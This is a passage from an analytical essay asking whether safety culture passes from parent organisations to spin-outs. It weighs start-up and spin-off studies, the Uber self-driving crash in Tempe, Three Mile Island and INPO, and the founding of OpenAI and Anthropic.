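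The 2019 paper is more useful on which practices founders bring with them. Founders were more likely to bring a practice if it suited a small new company, if they could define it clearly, and if they could tell what it achieved. At an AI lab, a rule that an outside team tests every model before release would be easy to define. It would be hard to define how to judge when a disturbing test result is serious enough to delay a launch, and even harder to tell what such judgement achieves.

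In the later paper, Feldman and colleagues split the ten practices into two groups and found a clear resemblance to the parent only for the six personnel practices (0.027). The estimate for the other four was 0.016, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Those four include open communication, following procedures and who gets the final say, the practices on the list closest to a safety culture. The Danish data give no good reason to think that founders readily carry such practices over from the parent, although the difference between the two estimates is too small to prove that they don't.

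Start-ups may also become more like established firms in general over time. Their similarity to those firms was about 0.002 higher for each year since the founder had left the parent. At that rate, it would take more than eleven years to match the 0.023 that came from having worked at the parent. None of the start-ups was that old, and the 0.002 figure comes from comparing younger start-ups with older ones rather than following any of them over time. The survey also recorded both the start-ups and their parents in 2009, when the founders had been gone for almost three years on average, so it doesn't show the parents as the founders knew them.

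### Founders who left in disagreement

Of the 91 Danish founders, 20 (about 22%) had left at least partly because they were unhappy with their old employer. These 20 are the closest match in the data to the people who founded Anthropic, but the category is based on two survey questions about dissatisfaction, so it may include people who simply disliked their boss.

Founders who had quarrelled with their employer started companies that were less similar to established firms in general, by 0.015. Because that figure covers all established firms, it doesn't show whether the founders were reacting against their former employer in particular. Feldman and colleagues therefore also tested whether disagreement reduced the extra similarity between a start-up and its parent, the firm the founder had left. They found no reduction. The estimate was 0.008, which if anything means slightly more similarity,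 and they comment that such founders "cannot help themselves but to mimic the parent organization". In their conclusion, however, they describe disagreement as an exception to the rule that founders adopt their parent's practices.

The numbers are too imprecise to support either statement. The estimate of 0.008 has a standard error of 0.02, and the usual 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction:

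0.008 ± 1.96 × 0.02, or from −0.031 to +0.047.

In this version of the calculation, companies whose founders had not left in disagreement were closer to their parents by 0.021. An estimate of −0.021 for disagreement would mean that it wipes out inheritance completely, and an estimate of +0.021 would mean that it doubles inheritance. Both values lie well within the range, so the test can rule out neither. Even if the published 0.02 was really 0.015, the lowest figure that rounds to it, the range would still just reach −0.021.

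Twenty companies are too few for this comparison. With a standard deviation of 0.075, the average similarity of 20 pairs has a standard error of 0.075/√20, or about 0.017. For the other 71 pairs it is about 0.009. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(0.017² + 0.009²), or 0.019, almost exactly what the researchers reported. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a complete cancellation, they would have needed about 580 start-ups matched to their parents, more than six times as many as they had.

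Klepper and Thompson's model predicts that people who leave over one issue will keep most of their old habits. That may well be right, and the Danish survey's result is consistent with it, but the result would probably have been much the same if the prediction were wrong.

### Law firms and medical devices

In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (2005), the sociologist Damon Phillips studied law firms in Silicon Valley and found that founders reproduced their old firm's personnel practices, especially if they had worked there a long time. They were more likely to promote women if women had held senior positions at the old firm, and less likely if women had mostly held junior ones. Founders copied these practices even though partners who set up on their own did so mainly because they disagreed with the old firm's norms. According to Feldman and colleagues,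 they disagreed about how to organise work, how to share profits and how careers should progress.

Keeping women in junior posts is a closer parallel to safety culture than a bonus scheme is. It was more like what Schein calls a basic assumption, about who was suitable for which job, than a policy, which few partners would have defended. Founders seem to have taken that assumption with them without deciding to. An AI researcher could similarly absorb a sense of whose objections can hold up a release. However, the pattern did not appear in every kind of new law firm, and copying may be unusually easy in a profession with one standard career ladder.

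Other well-known studies are about new firms' success rather than their culture. Phillips's earlier paper, *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002), followed Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996 and found that the people and routines a new firm took from its parent improved its chances of survival while reducing the parent's. Aaron Chatterji's *Spawned with a Silver Spoon?* (2009) compared new makers of medical devices. Those whose founders came from established device companies did better than other newcomers, and the advantage seemed to come less from technology than from knowing how to deal with regulators and sell to customers. Derrien, Gonzales-Hishinuma and Landier, in *Founder Factories*, score employers by how often their former staff go on to found unusually large companies.

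Chatterji's result illustrates why skills and culture need separate evidence. Someone who has spent years getting medical devices approved will know which trials a regulator wants and how to present the results. That knowledge is as useful to a founder who wants approval with as little testing as possible as it is to one who cares a great deal about patients.

### When a whole business unit leaves

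Cronqvist, Low and Nilsson (2007), in *Does Corporate Culture Matter for Firm Policies?*, studied 286 corporate spin-offs between 1980 and 2005. Unlike a departing founder, a spun-off unit takes its staff, products, customers and a share of the debts with it. The same people keep following the old routines, often in the same building, so nobody has to rebuild them from memory. There is usually no quarrel, and the unit did not choose to leave.

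The researchers studied 12 financial and operating policies, such as investment, debt, dividends and spending on research, rather than measuring culture directly. For each policy, they estimated how far a firm departed from what its industry, size and profitability would predict, then checked whether spin-offs departed in the same direction as their parents. Spin-offs tended to do so on all 12 policies. For example, if a parent had unusually little debt for its type of business, its former unit tended to as well. All 12 associations were still positive when the researchers measured the policies from ten years after the split onwards, although by then more than three-quarters of the pairs had dropped out of the data.

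*Corporate Culture Matters For Firm Policies, Study Finds*, Ohio State University's summary of a later version of the study, reports that 67% of spin-offs had investment policies closer to their parent's than to those of similar firms in their industry. Chance alone would give about 50%.

An entire organisation moved intact in these spin-offs, so inheritance should be strong here if it is strong anywhere. Yet a parent's peculiarities accounted on average for only about 9% of the differences among spin-offs, partly because statistical noise lowers such estimates. Founders who take only what they remember will probably reproduce less of the parent than these spin-offs did.

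The spin-offs resembled their parent companies more closely when the parent had developed them internally rather than bought them, and when the parent was older. Even the younger half of the parents had been in the researchers' database of listed companies for an average of 14 years, nearly three times as long as OpenAI had existed when Anthropic's founders left. If a culture takes time to become established, OpenAI's may not have been established enough in 2020 for Anthropic to inherit it.

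The 18% of spin-offs with a chief executive from outside had policies somewhat less like their parents', but the difference could be due to chance. Cronqvist and colleagues infer that the habits belong to the group rather than its leader. If so, people who leave together, as Anthropic's founders did, would be more likely to bring their former employer's habits with them than a single executive who sets up alone.

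### How long a founding culture lasts

What founders bring with them matters only if it lasts. In *Set in Stone* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues tracked 6,917 listed American companies from 2002 to 2021. They used software to search the part of earnings calls where executives answer analysts' questions for words related to five values: innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. The sum of the five is a company's culture score. A high score means that executives talk about these values a lot, so it mainly measures what Schein calls espoused values. Li and colleagues got similar results when they used employee reviews instead, which makes it less likely that they were only measuring how executives talk.

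The researchers divided companies into four groups by score. The top and bottom groups were about 14 points apart at first and still about 8 points apart ten years later. Most of the narrowing came in the first few years, as one would expect if some companies were having an unusual year when the researchers sorted them.

A company's score around the time it went public was the best single predictor of its later scores. A company one standard deviation above average at that point later scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar firms. This is evidence for imprinting, but the "initial" culture was often measured long after founding, since half of the companies with known founding dates were at least nine years old when they went public. By that age, companies have already gone through a good deal of hiring, compromise and competition. AI labs may change most in those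 early years, which the study doesn't cover.

The researchers also checked whether the effect depended on founders staying at the company. When they removed every year in which a founder was chief executive or sat on the board, early culture still predicted later culture, but its influence now faded with time. This agrees with the experiments on planted norms, where a single remaining accomplice helped a great deal to maintain a norm. It also suggests that a lab whose founders still run it, such as Anthropic, would find it harder to keep its early culture after they leave.

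Li and colleagues then examined several possible sources of founders' values, but former employers were not among them. Founders whose surnames suggested ancestry in countries where people tend to avoid uncertainty tended to create companies with higher scores, as did founders born in racially diverse counties. Founders who started work during a recession tended to create companies with lower scores. These findings favour selection, because most of these influences came long before the founder joined any parent company. They do not rule out inheritance, which the researchers didn't test for founders.

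Experienced managers do seem to carry something with them when they change companies. When a hired chief executive had spent at least three years at one company and then at least three running another, the culture of the first was associated with policies at the second. But in a separate analysis of companies that had employed such executives, the identity of the chief executive accounted for only 1% of the explained variation in culture scores, and the identity of the company for 95%. Newcomers, even powerful ones, mostly adapt to the existing culture. Founders have no existing culture to adapt to, which is one reason to expect more transfer from them than from hired managers.

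The study also complicates Ahn and Greve's finding about tenure. Li and colleagues found that employees whose values fit poorly with their company's are more likely to leave, and that chief executives who fit poorly are more likely to be gone within three years. Long tenure therefore partly reflects having suited the company from the start. If founders with long tenures build companies like their old employer, they may have learned its values there or stayed because they already shared them.

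It is also unclear how far results from ordinary listed companies apply to AI. Li and colleagues cite research by Giuliano and Nunn, which found that societies gave up their traditions sooner where the climate between the years 500 and 1900 had varied more from one generation to the next, because the old ways were less useful there. Li and colleagues suggest that major technological disruption or new regulation could loosen a company's culture in the same way. AI labs have already been through a lot of technological disruption, and they expect more regulation.

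### No measure of safety

None of these researchers tried to measure how a company treats safety. They studied themes in employee reviews, bonuses and job rotation, promotions in law firms, debt and dividends, and how often executives mention teamwork. The closest topic to safety in this literature is appetite for risk. Li and colleagues describe a study by Fahlenbrach and others in which banks' performance in the 1998 crisis predicted their performance in the next financial crisis, including how likely they were to fail. The banks had apparently kept their appetite for risk even after it had hurt them. This is evidence that an appetite for risk lasts within one organisation, but it doesn't show whether people take it with them when they leave.

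These studies support the claim that safety culture moves with founders only if it transfers like the practices the researchers measured. It might transfer less easily, because it is hard to define, its benefits are mostly invisible and it often costs money. But people who leave an AI lab over safety have thought about it far more than most founders have thought about job rotation, which might make it easier to transfer.

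Even if safety were typical of the traits these studies measured, an effect as small as the one in Denmark would be impossible to detect among a handful of AI labs. When an unrelated firm resembles a spin-out more closely than its parent does four times in ten, one lab's resemblance to OpenAI is very weak evidence that it inherited anything. The statistics justify a mild expectation that a spin-out will be somewhat more like its parent than like other labs, whether the parent was careful or careless.

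## Case histories from driverless cars and nuclear power

Statistical studies of start-ups leave out safety because it rarely shows up in surveys or share prices. Accident investigators can learn much more about it, since they interview staff, read internal memos and publish what they find. They have done this at driverless-car and nuclear power organisations that had each hired heavily from one well-known employer.

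### Two engineers leave Google

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and two of the project's leading engineers left in 2016. Anthony Levandowski left in January and co-founded Otto, which worked on driverless trucks. Uber bought Otto in August and put Levandowski in charge of all its self-driving work. Chris Urmson, who had led the Google project's engineering, left Google the same month and soon founded Aurora with Sterling Anderson, from Tesla, and Drew Bagnell, from Uber.

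Levandowski took files from Google and pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret, but there is less sign that he brought Google's caution to Uber. In December 2016, while he led its self-driving work, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required and Google held. It stopped a week later, when the state revoked the cars' registrations.

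Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), in Pittsburgh in 2015, largely with roboticists from Carnegie Mellon University, so the unit was not itself a spin-out from Google. Levandowski ran it for only about eight months. Eric Meyhofer, one of the Carnegie Mellon recruits, took over in spring 2017, while Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, was suing Uber over the files. Uber fired Levandowski in May, and Meyhofer was still in charge of ATG in March 2018, when one of its cars killed someone.

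### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that ATG had fitted with its own driving system hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

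The car's sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore never detected that she was crossing the road, and ATG had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. ATG had designed it to then wait one second, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake at full force after that if it was too late to prevent the crash. ATG had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

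The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed ATG's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with the complacency that sets in when people monitor a machine that usually works. It called ATG's failings "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no safety plan and nobody whose only job was safety. The head of operations also handled safety, without any experience in it. ATG had a list of core values and a drug-testing policy, but it applied the policy so loosely that nobody tested the operator even after the fatal crash. Supervisors rarely watched the camera footage of operators, although the few videos they checked had exposed 18 people breaking the phone rules in under a year. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers,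 but the software ATG was building made no allowance for jaywalkers.

About five months before the crash, ATG had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It did this because a new tablet had simplified the second person's note-taking. It had reasons, too, for switching off Volvo's automatic braking and delaying its own. But each decision removed a layer of protection, and nobody at ATG was responsible for assessing their combined effect.

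ATG stopped testing the next day and resumed that December, with many changes:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Videos that supervisors seldom watched | Cameras that sound a chime and alert a supervisor when the driver looks away |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off | On |
| ATG's emergency braking | After a one-second delay, and only to prevent a crash | Without the delay, even if only to soften a crash |
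| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Independent safety department |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph, on a one-mile loop |

In ATG's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The company also brought in a former NTSB chairman, Christopher Hart, to advise on safety culture, as KQED reported, and hired a head of operational safety from aviation who had already built a safety management system for a previous employer. The aviation hire is the clearest transfer of safety practice in Uber's story. The practice came from another industry, through someone whose job was to install it, after a death had made the need obvious. ATG expected the full system to take until 2024, and the NTSB wrote only that the changes began to address the problem.

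### Aurora's record

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report* (2025) organises the company's practices around a safety case, a structured body of evidence that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. Aurora completed its safety case before taking drivers out of its trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. In October 2024 the company postponed its driverless launch from the end of that year to the following April so that it could finish the work. The delay is better evidence of a safety culture than the report, because Aurora gave something up by waiting. Aurora has since published a favourable audit of its safety case by a firm it hired.

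In early 2026 Aurora told shareholders that its trucks had driven more than 250,000 miles without a driver and had a perfect safety record. TechSpot, which reported this, added that many of the trucks still carried an observer because manufacturers such as Paccar insisted. The distance is too short to show much about fatal crashes. The American death rate is a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cover 250,000 miles without a death more than 99 times in 100. ATG's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, while its safety culture was poor.

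The contrast between the careless company and the careful one that came out of Google's project is weaker evidence against inheritance than it first appears, because Levandowski had been gone for ten months when the Tempe crash happened, and ATG took the second person out of the cars after he left. The San Francisco episode is stronger evidence, because he was in charge and did not bring even a formal practice, getting the permit, from Google. Urmson and Levandowski had worked on the same project for years, so their different conduct afterwards points towards selection.

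Aurora's safety practice also has mixed origins. Aurora agreed to buy ATG from Uber in December 2020, and so acquired the safety department that ATG had built after the crash. ATG had released its own framework for safety cases that August, according to The Star's *Uber expands self-driving safety report after NTSB slams culture* (2020). Nat Beuse, a former official at the federal road-safety agency, was ATG's head of safety when Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* appeared, and is now Aurora's chief safety officer. The crash in Tempe may therefore have shaped Aurora's safety practice as much as anything its founders learned at Google.

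### Navy veterans at Three Mile Island

Many more people moved from the nuclear navy into civilian power. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme for over three decades, and his office controlled reactor design, officer selection and training, and ship inspections. The Navy was the main source of experienced operators for civilian plants, as Walker recounts in *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history of the worst commercial reactor accident in the US.

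All four men who handled the first minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, had Navy nuclear training. If former employees carry a safety culture with them, these men should have brought the Navy's into the control room. At 4 a.m. some pumps failed. Within seconds a relief valve opened, as it should have, and the reactor shut itself down. But the valve then stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping. The valve's indicator light showed only whether the current that opened it was on. The light was off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed.

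The operators had no gauge for the water around the reactor's core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank in which a cushion of steam keeps the pressure steady. That level was rising because water was flowing through the tank towards the stuck valve. The operators feared that the tank would fill up and leave them unable to control the pressure. The emergency pumps had started automatically and were replacing the lost water, but about four and a half minutes into the accident the shift foreman had one of them switched off and the other cut back sharply. The leak lasted over two hours before a supervisor from the next shift had it closed off, and about half the core melted.

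Walker traces the fear of going solid to the men's training by the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which both taught them to avoid it. Some retellings blame the Navy instead. The Navy had given the men a good grounding in how reactors work, but their civilian courses concentrated on routine tasks, minor faults and memorising material. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island judged the civilian training inadequate, although it found that the training met the regulator's standard and that the plant's candidates scored above the national average in licensing exams.

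Even better operators might not have known of the danger, because a warning about it never reached the plant. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also turned off emergency pumps by mistake, but one of them found the open valve after 22 minutes. The manufacturer's safety experts saw the danger and drafted a memo telling plant owners not to shut off emergency cooling, but the company never sent it. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), pressed the matter as far as two of the commissioners. On March 29, 1979, the day after the accident, one of them asked staff for a report.

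The Navy veterans had come to Three Mile Island as operators and shift supervisors, so they did not decide how the company trained people or which warnings the manufacturer passed on. In the Navy, Rickover's office had handled both, and the veterans could bring only their own habits to a civilian plant.

### What the new institute added

Within months the utilities created something closer to it, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chief executive, the retired vice admiral Dennis Wilkinson, attended the closing meeting of every plant inspection, according to a former colleague in Nuclear News (2018). The second, Zack Pate, had been Rickover's special assistant. In a letter about Rickover's influence, Pate (2015) counted 65 veterans of the naval programme among INPO's roughly 400 employees around 1990. They held nine of the top 11 jobs. Other veterans of the programme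 ran utilities, and two retired admirals chaired the NRC, one after the other, from 1986 to 1991.

Pate is clear about the values these people brought, such as high standards, accountability and putting safety first, but less clear about specific practices. Inspection is probably the most likely practice to have come with them, since the Navy was already sending boards of examiners to test the crews of its nuclear ships. Pate also stresses the trust between veterans. In 1989, for example, an Energy Department official ordered INPO to stop setting up an international counterpart, but the energy secretary, another retired admiral from Rickover's programme, met Pate and withdrew the order. Pate is an insider praising a former boss, but admits that some veterans resented Rickover's methods. The 1989 example also shows that a network of old colleagues can be useful whether or not it makes anyone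 more careful.

INPO could not give orders as Rickover could. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the methods it used instead. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, including staff from other utilities, inspects each plant and watches its operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the grade privately. If a company ignores the findings, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but suspension would make insurance harder to get, and the industry's mutual insurer was already reading the inspection reports. INPO also circulates accounts of mishaps, which the industry had failed to do after Davis-Besse.

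Every year INPO also ranks the companies from best to worst in a closed session with their chief executives, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Executives accepted this because they believed that another accident anywhere would hurt them all. Rees's *Hostages of each other*, a study based on more than a hundred interviews, takes its title from that belief.

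INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, let alone the Navy. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC became stricter in the same period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits any safety culture to protesters who forced the industry and its regulators to take faults seriously. An INPO executive interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) mainly credits the utilities' staff.

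These figures also mostly measure something profitable, since a reactor that rarely shuts down unexpectedly is safer but also sells more electricity. Where safety and output conflicted, the record is worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) identifies Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse as the most egregious cases of recent decades. At Millstone, a large number of unresolved safety problems came to light in the mid-1990s, including refuelling practices that broke the terms of its licence. At Davis-Besse, workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO had been inspecting both plants for years, and it acknowledges that shortfalls in safety culture contributed to the damage at Davis-Besse.

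### When a practice survives a move

Former Navy staff worked in civilian control rooms before and after the 1979 accident. Afterwards, many more of them held senior jobs, and they had an organisation that could inspect every plant and embarrass its chief executive. Uber's reforms were similar. Experienced outsiders ran a separate department with the power to change how the company tested its cars. In both cases, safety practice took hold when the people who brought it had authority and somebody else checked the work.

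The founders of an AI lab have authority from the first day, which the veterans at Three Mile Island never had. In that respect, they are better placed to reproduce a safety culture, if they have one. But they start without outside checks, which were much easier to build in nuclear power because of three features of that industry.

Reactor engineers largely agreed on what they were trying to prevent. By 1967 a government task force had examined how a loss of coolant might lead to a meltdown and a breach of the containment building, so an inspector in the 1980s could ask whether a crew would recognise such a loss. AI researchers still disagree about which catastrophes are plausible and what the early signs would be.

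Nuclear plants also had frequent small failures that everyone could count. Each plant had six emergency shutdowns per year, so a utility soon learned whether it was improving. AI systems produce many incidents, but labs have not agreed on an equivalent measure.

INPO also worked alongside a regulator, the NRC, that licensed every plant and could close it. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, partly on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is so strong. That change may soon show how much INPO's methods depend on the regulator. Governments have only begun to supervise AI developers, so a lab that ignored its peers would have less to fear than a nuclear operator that ignored INPO.

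Competition makes INPO even harder to copy. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Oil & Gas Journal listed the obstacles as a fragmented industry, antitrust law and companies' wish to protect proprietary information. Fragmentation is less of a problem in AI because there are few leading labs, but they compete directly and guard their methods closely. Like the utilities, they may have reason to fear one another's accidents, since a disaster at one lab could bring restrictions on all of them. That would give even a lab with no inherited safety culture a motive to accept inspection.

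## Founders' accounts and early documents: from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

Founders have started AI labs partly because they feared a rival would be careless. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a more careful alternative to Google, and Anthropic began five years later as a more careful alternative to OpenAI. Both groups of founders left some documents from the time, which are usually better evidence than their later accounts because each company now benefits from its own version of the story.

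### The careful alternative to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) describe protecting humanity from AI's risks as Altman and Musk's common cause. Their new lab, OpenAI, was a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish. The founders chose this approach to ownership and openness in reaction to Google, whose approach was the opposite, but they had partly moved away from it within three years.

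By April 2018, when it published its Charter, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The Charter described how OpenAI would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.

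OpenAI's commitment to being at the cutting edge affected what it built from then on. Its promise to stand aside applied to a situation that might never arise, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. Desmarais (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention this promise (*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*).

To stay at the cutting edge, OpenAI had to keep up with Google. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board that year, emailed that OpenAI had no chance of mattering against competitors like DeepMind without a complete overhaul. Altman later testified that the words were "burned into my memory" (Quartz, 2026). Before Musk's email, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, had told Congress in written testimony that much of the lab's research was about pushing the frontier of AI capabilities (Clark,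 2018). The testimony listed safety research as one of the lab's contributions, alongside new algorithms and a system that played the video game Dota 2.

Future Anthropic founders also helped write OpenAI's Charter. In a 2026 account of the split, also published by To Vima, Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reports that Dario Amodei contributed more to the Charter than OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did. This complicates any claim that Anthropic inherited OpenAI's approach to safety, since some of that approach came from the people who later left.

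### The release of GPT-2

OpenAI first publicly tested its caution about publishing with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI withheld it, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing people found GPT-2's text and how well software could detect it.

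Several of Anthropic's founders worked on the release of GPT-2. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation Anthropic published in late 2024, one of them recalls sitting in an English airport, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that it actually worked. Another describes the launch as a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" that they did together before doing a much larger one at Anthropic.

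The staged release of GPT-2 was an innovation, and it gave the group practice in testing a model for misuse before releasing it. It is weaker evidence of a culture that puts safety first when that requires sacrifice, because OpenAI had no product to delay and withholding the model brought it a great deal of publicity. Other researchers criticised the decision, and by August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University had trained a model of the same size.

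In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and sold access to it. This was both cautious and commercially useful, because OpenAI could cut off abusive users and charge the rest. Access to GPT-3 became the company's first commercial product.

### Why the founders left

When Amodei's departure became public on December 29, 2020, neither side mentioned a quarrel. OpenAI (2020) said Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman said the company's focus on safety had never been stronger. Amodei had told staff everyone shared the same goal of safe AGI.

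Later accounts differ on whether commercialisation was one reason Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. A profile in Fortune reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI emphasised commercial products too much over safety. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei denies both that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and that they disliked commercialisation. Amodei, who had been involved in commercialising GPT-3, says the question was how to do such things.

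The documents from 2020 support a middle position. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He put OpenAI in the market group. According to Hagey, he thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, so he did not object to commerce as such, but he clearly thought OpenAI had too much of it. One founder says in *Building Anthropic* that they argued for a long time for a non-profit that would only do safety research, and lost.

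When the founders describe their disagreements with OpenAI over safety, they speak mostly of principles and trust, and seldom name a decision in which OpenAI overruled them and took a risk they thought unacceptable. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure* lists the subjects of disagreement as governance, safety studies and release strategies. Amodei says people at the top decided these matters, even though he led the GPT-3 project. The most specific episode in Hagey's account is from 2017. An adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help governments and companies coordinate on AI, and Brockman proposed selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting.

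Only some of OpenAI's safety staff went to Anthropic, and other staff went too. OpenAI's main alignment team, which worked on making models do what people intend, had seven members at the time of the split. By mid-2022, four were still at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. The team's leader, Paul Christiano, had left to found the Alignment Research Center. Those who went to Anthropic included the head of interpretability and several policy staff, but also the engineers and researchers behind GPT-3. Amodei's group seems to have had its own identity. Hagey reports that colleagues called it "the pandas", and Amodei wore a panda outfit to his sister Daniela's wedding.

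Hagey describes the disputes over power and credit in detail. Dario Amodei, as research director, refused to let Brockman work on language models. When Altman asked Daniela Amodei, who co-led the language-model project, to find a way to include Brockman, she offered to step down instead. Dario was angry when Brockman and Altman left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. In 2019 Dario asked for a promotion and got it, along with a promise of the same publicity as Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In return, he agreed not to disparage other people's projects. In 2020 Brockman wrote a review accusing Daniela of creating bureaucracy to get her way, and she rebutted it point by point. When Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay, Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

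Hagey spoke to current and former employees of both companies, but most of these sources are anonymous and many had taken sides. Sutskever's sworn testimony (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, 2025) partly supports Hagey's account. In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's board, Sutskever had written that Amodei wanted to run all of the company's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that these conditions seemed unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, but admitted that he did not know precisely what they were. He also had a stake in the matter because he and Amodei had jointly set the direction of research.

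It is hard to separate the pursuit of power from concern for safety here. If Amodei believed that the people deciding on releases were untrustworthy, asking for control over research was a sensible way to make the lab safer, but an ambitious executive would have asked for the same thing. Both motives fit Klepper and Thompson's model, in which a manager leaves when the firm gives too little weight to their judgement. Both also easily explain the demand to report directly to the board, but it is harder to see how keeping Brockman off the language project made anyone safer.

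### Evidence from Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. The testimony mentioned Anthropic only in passing but gave some support to the founders' complaint about honesty. DW reported that Musk's lawyer cited a former board member's description of a "toxic culture of lying" and seven former officials who had called Altman untrustworthy. Altman disagreed, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Fortune (2026).

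Sutskever's view carries more weight than most because he was no ally of Anthropic. He told the board in 2023 that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and pitted executives against one another, and he wanted Altman gone. Yet that November, just after firing Altman, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the Amodeis joined a call about the plan and expressed both excitement and practical doubts. The talks ended almost at once. The Amodeis' interest is easier to explain if their quarrel was with OpenAI's leaders than if they believed nobody could make the organisation safe.

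KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman. But the jury was deciding Musk's claims and did not have to judge why Anthropic's founders had left.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified about an incident that reflects the company's culture when Anthropic's founders worked there. He said that at a staff meeting around the time Musk left, he called Musk's rushed plans for AGI unsafe and reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass and the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

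The story suited OpenAI, which was defending itself against Musk, but it is a good example of the social validation that Schein describes. It suggests that some people at OpenAI admired those who spoke up about risks, even to the lab's main funder. Anthropic's founders could have brought that habit with them. But Amodei was one of those who gave the trophy, so he helped create this part of OpenAI's culture as well as absorbing it.

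### How the explanation changed

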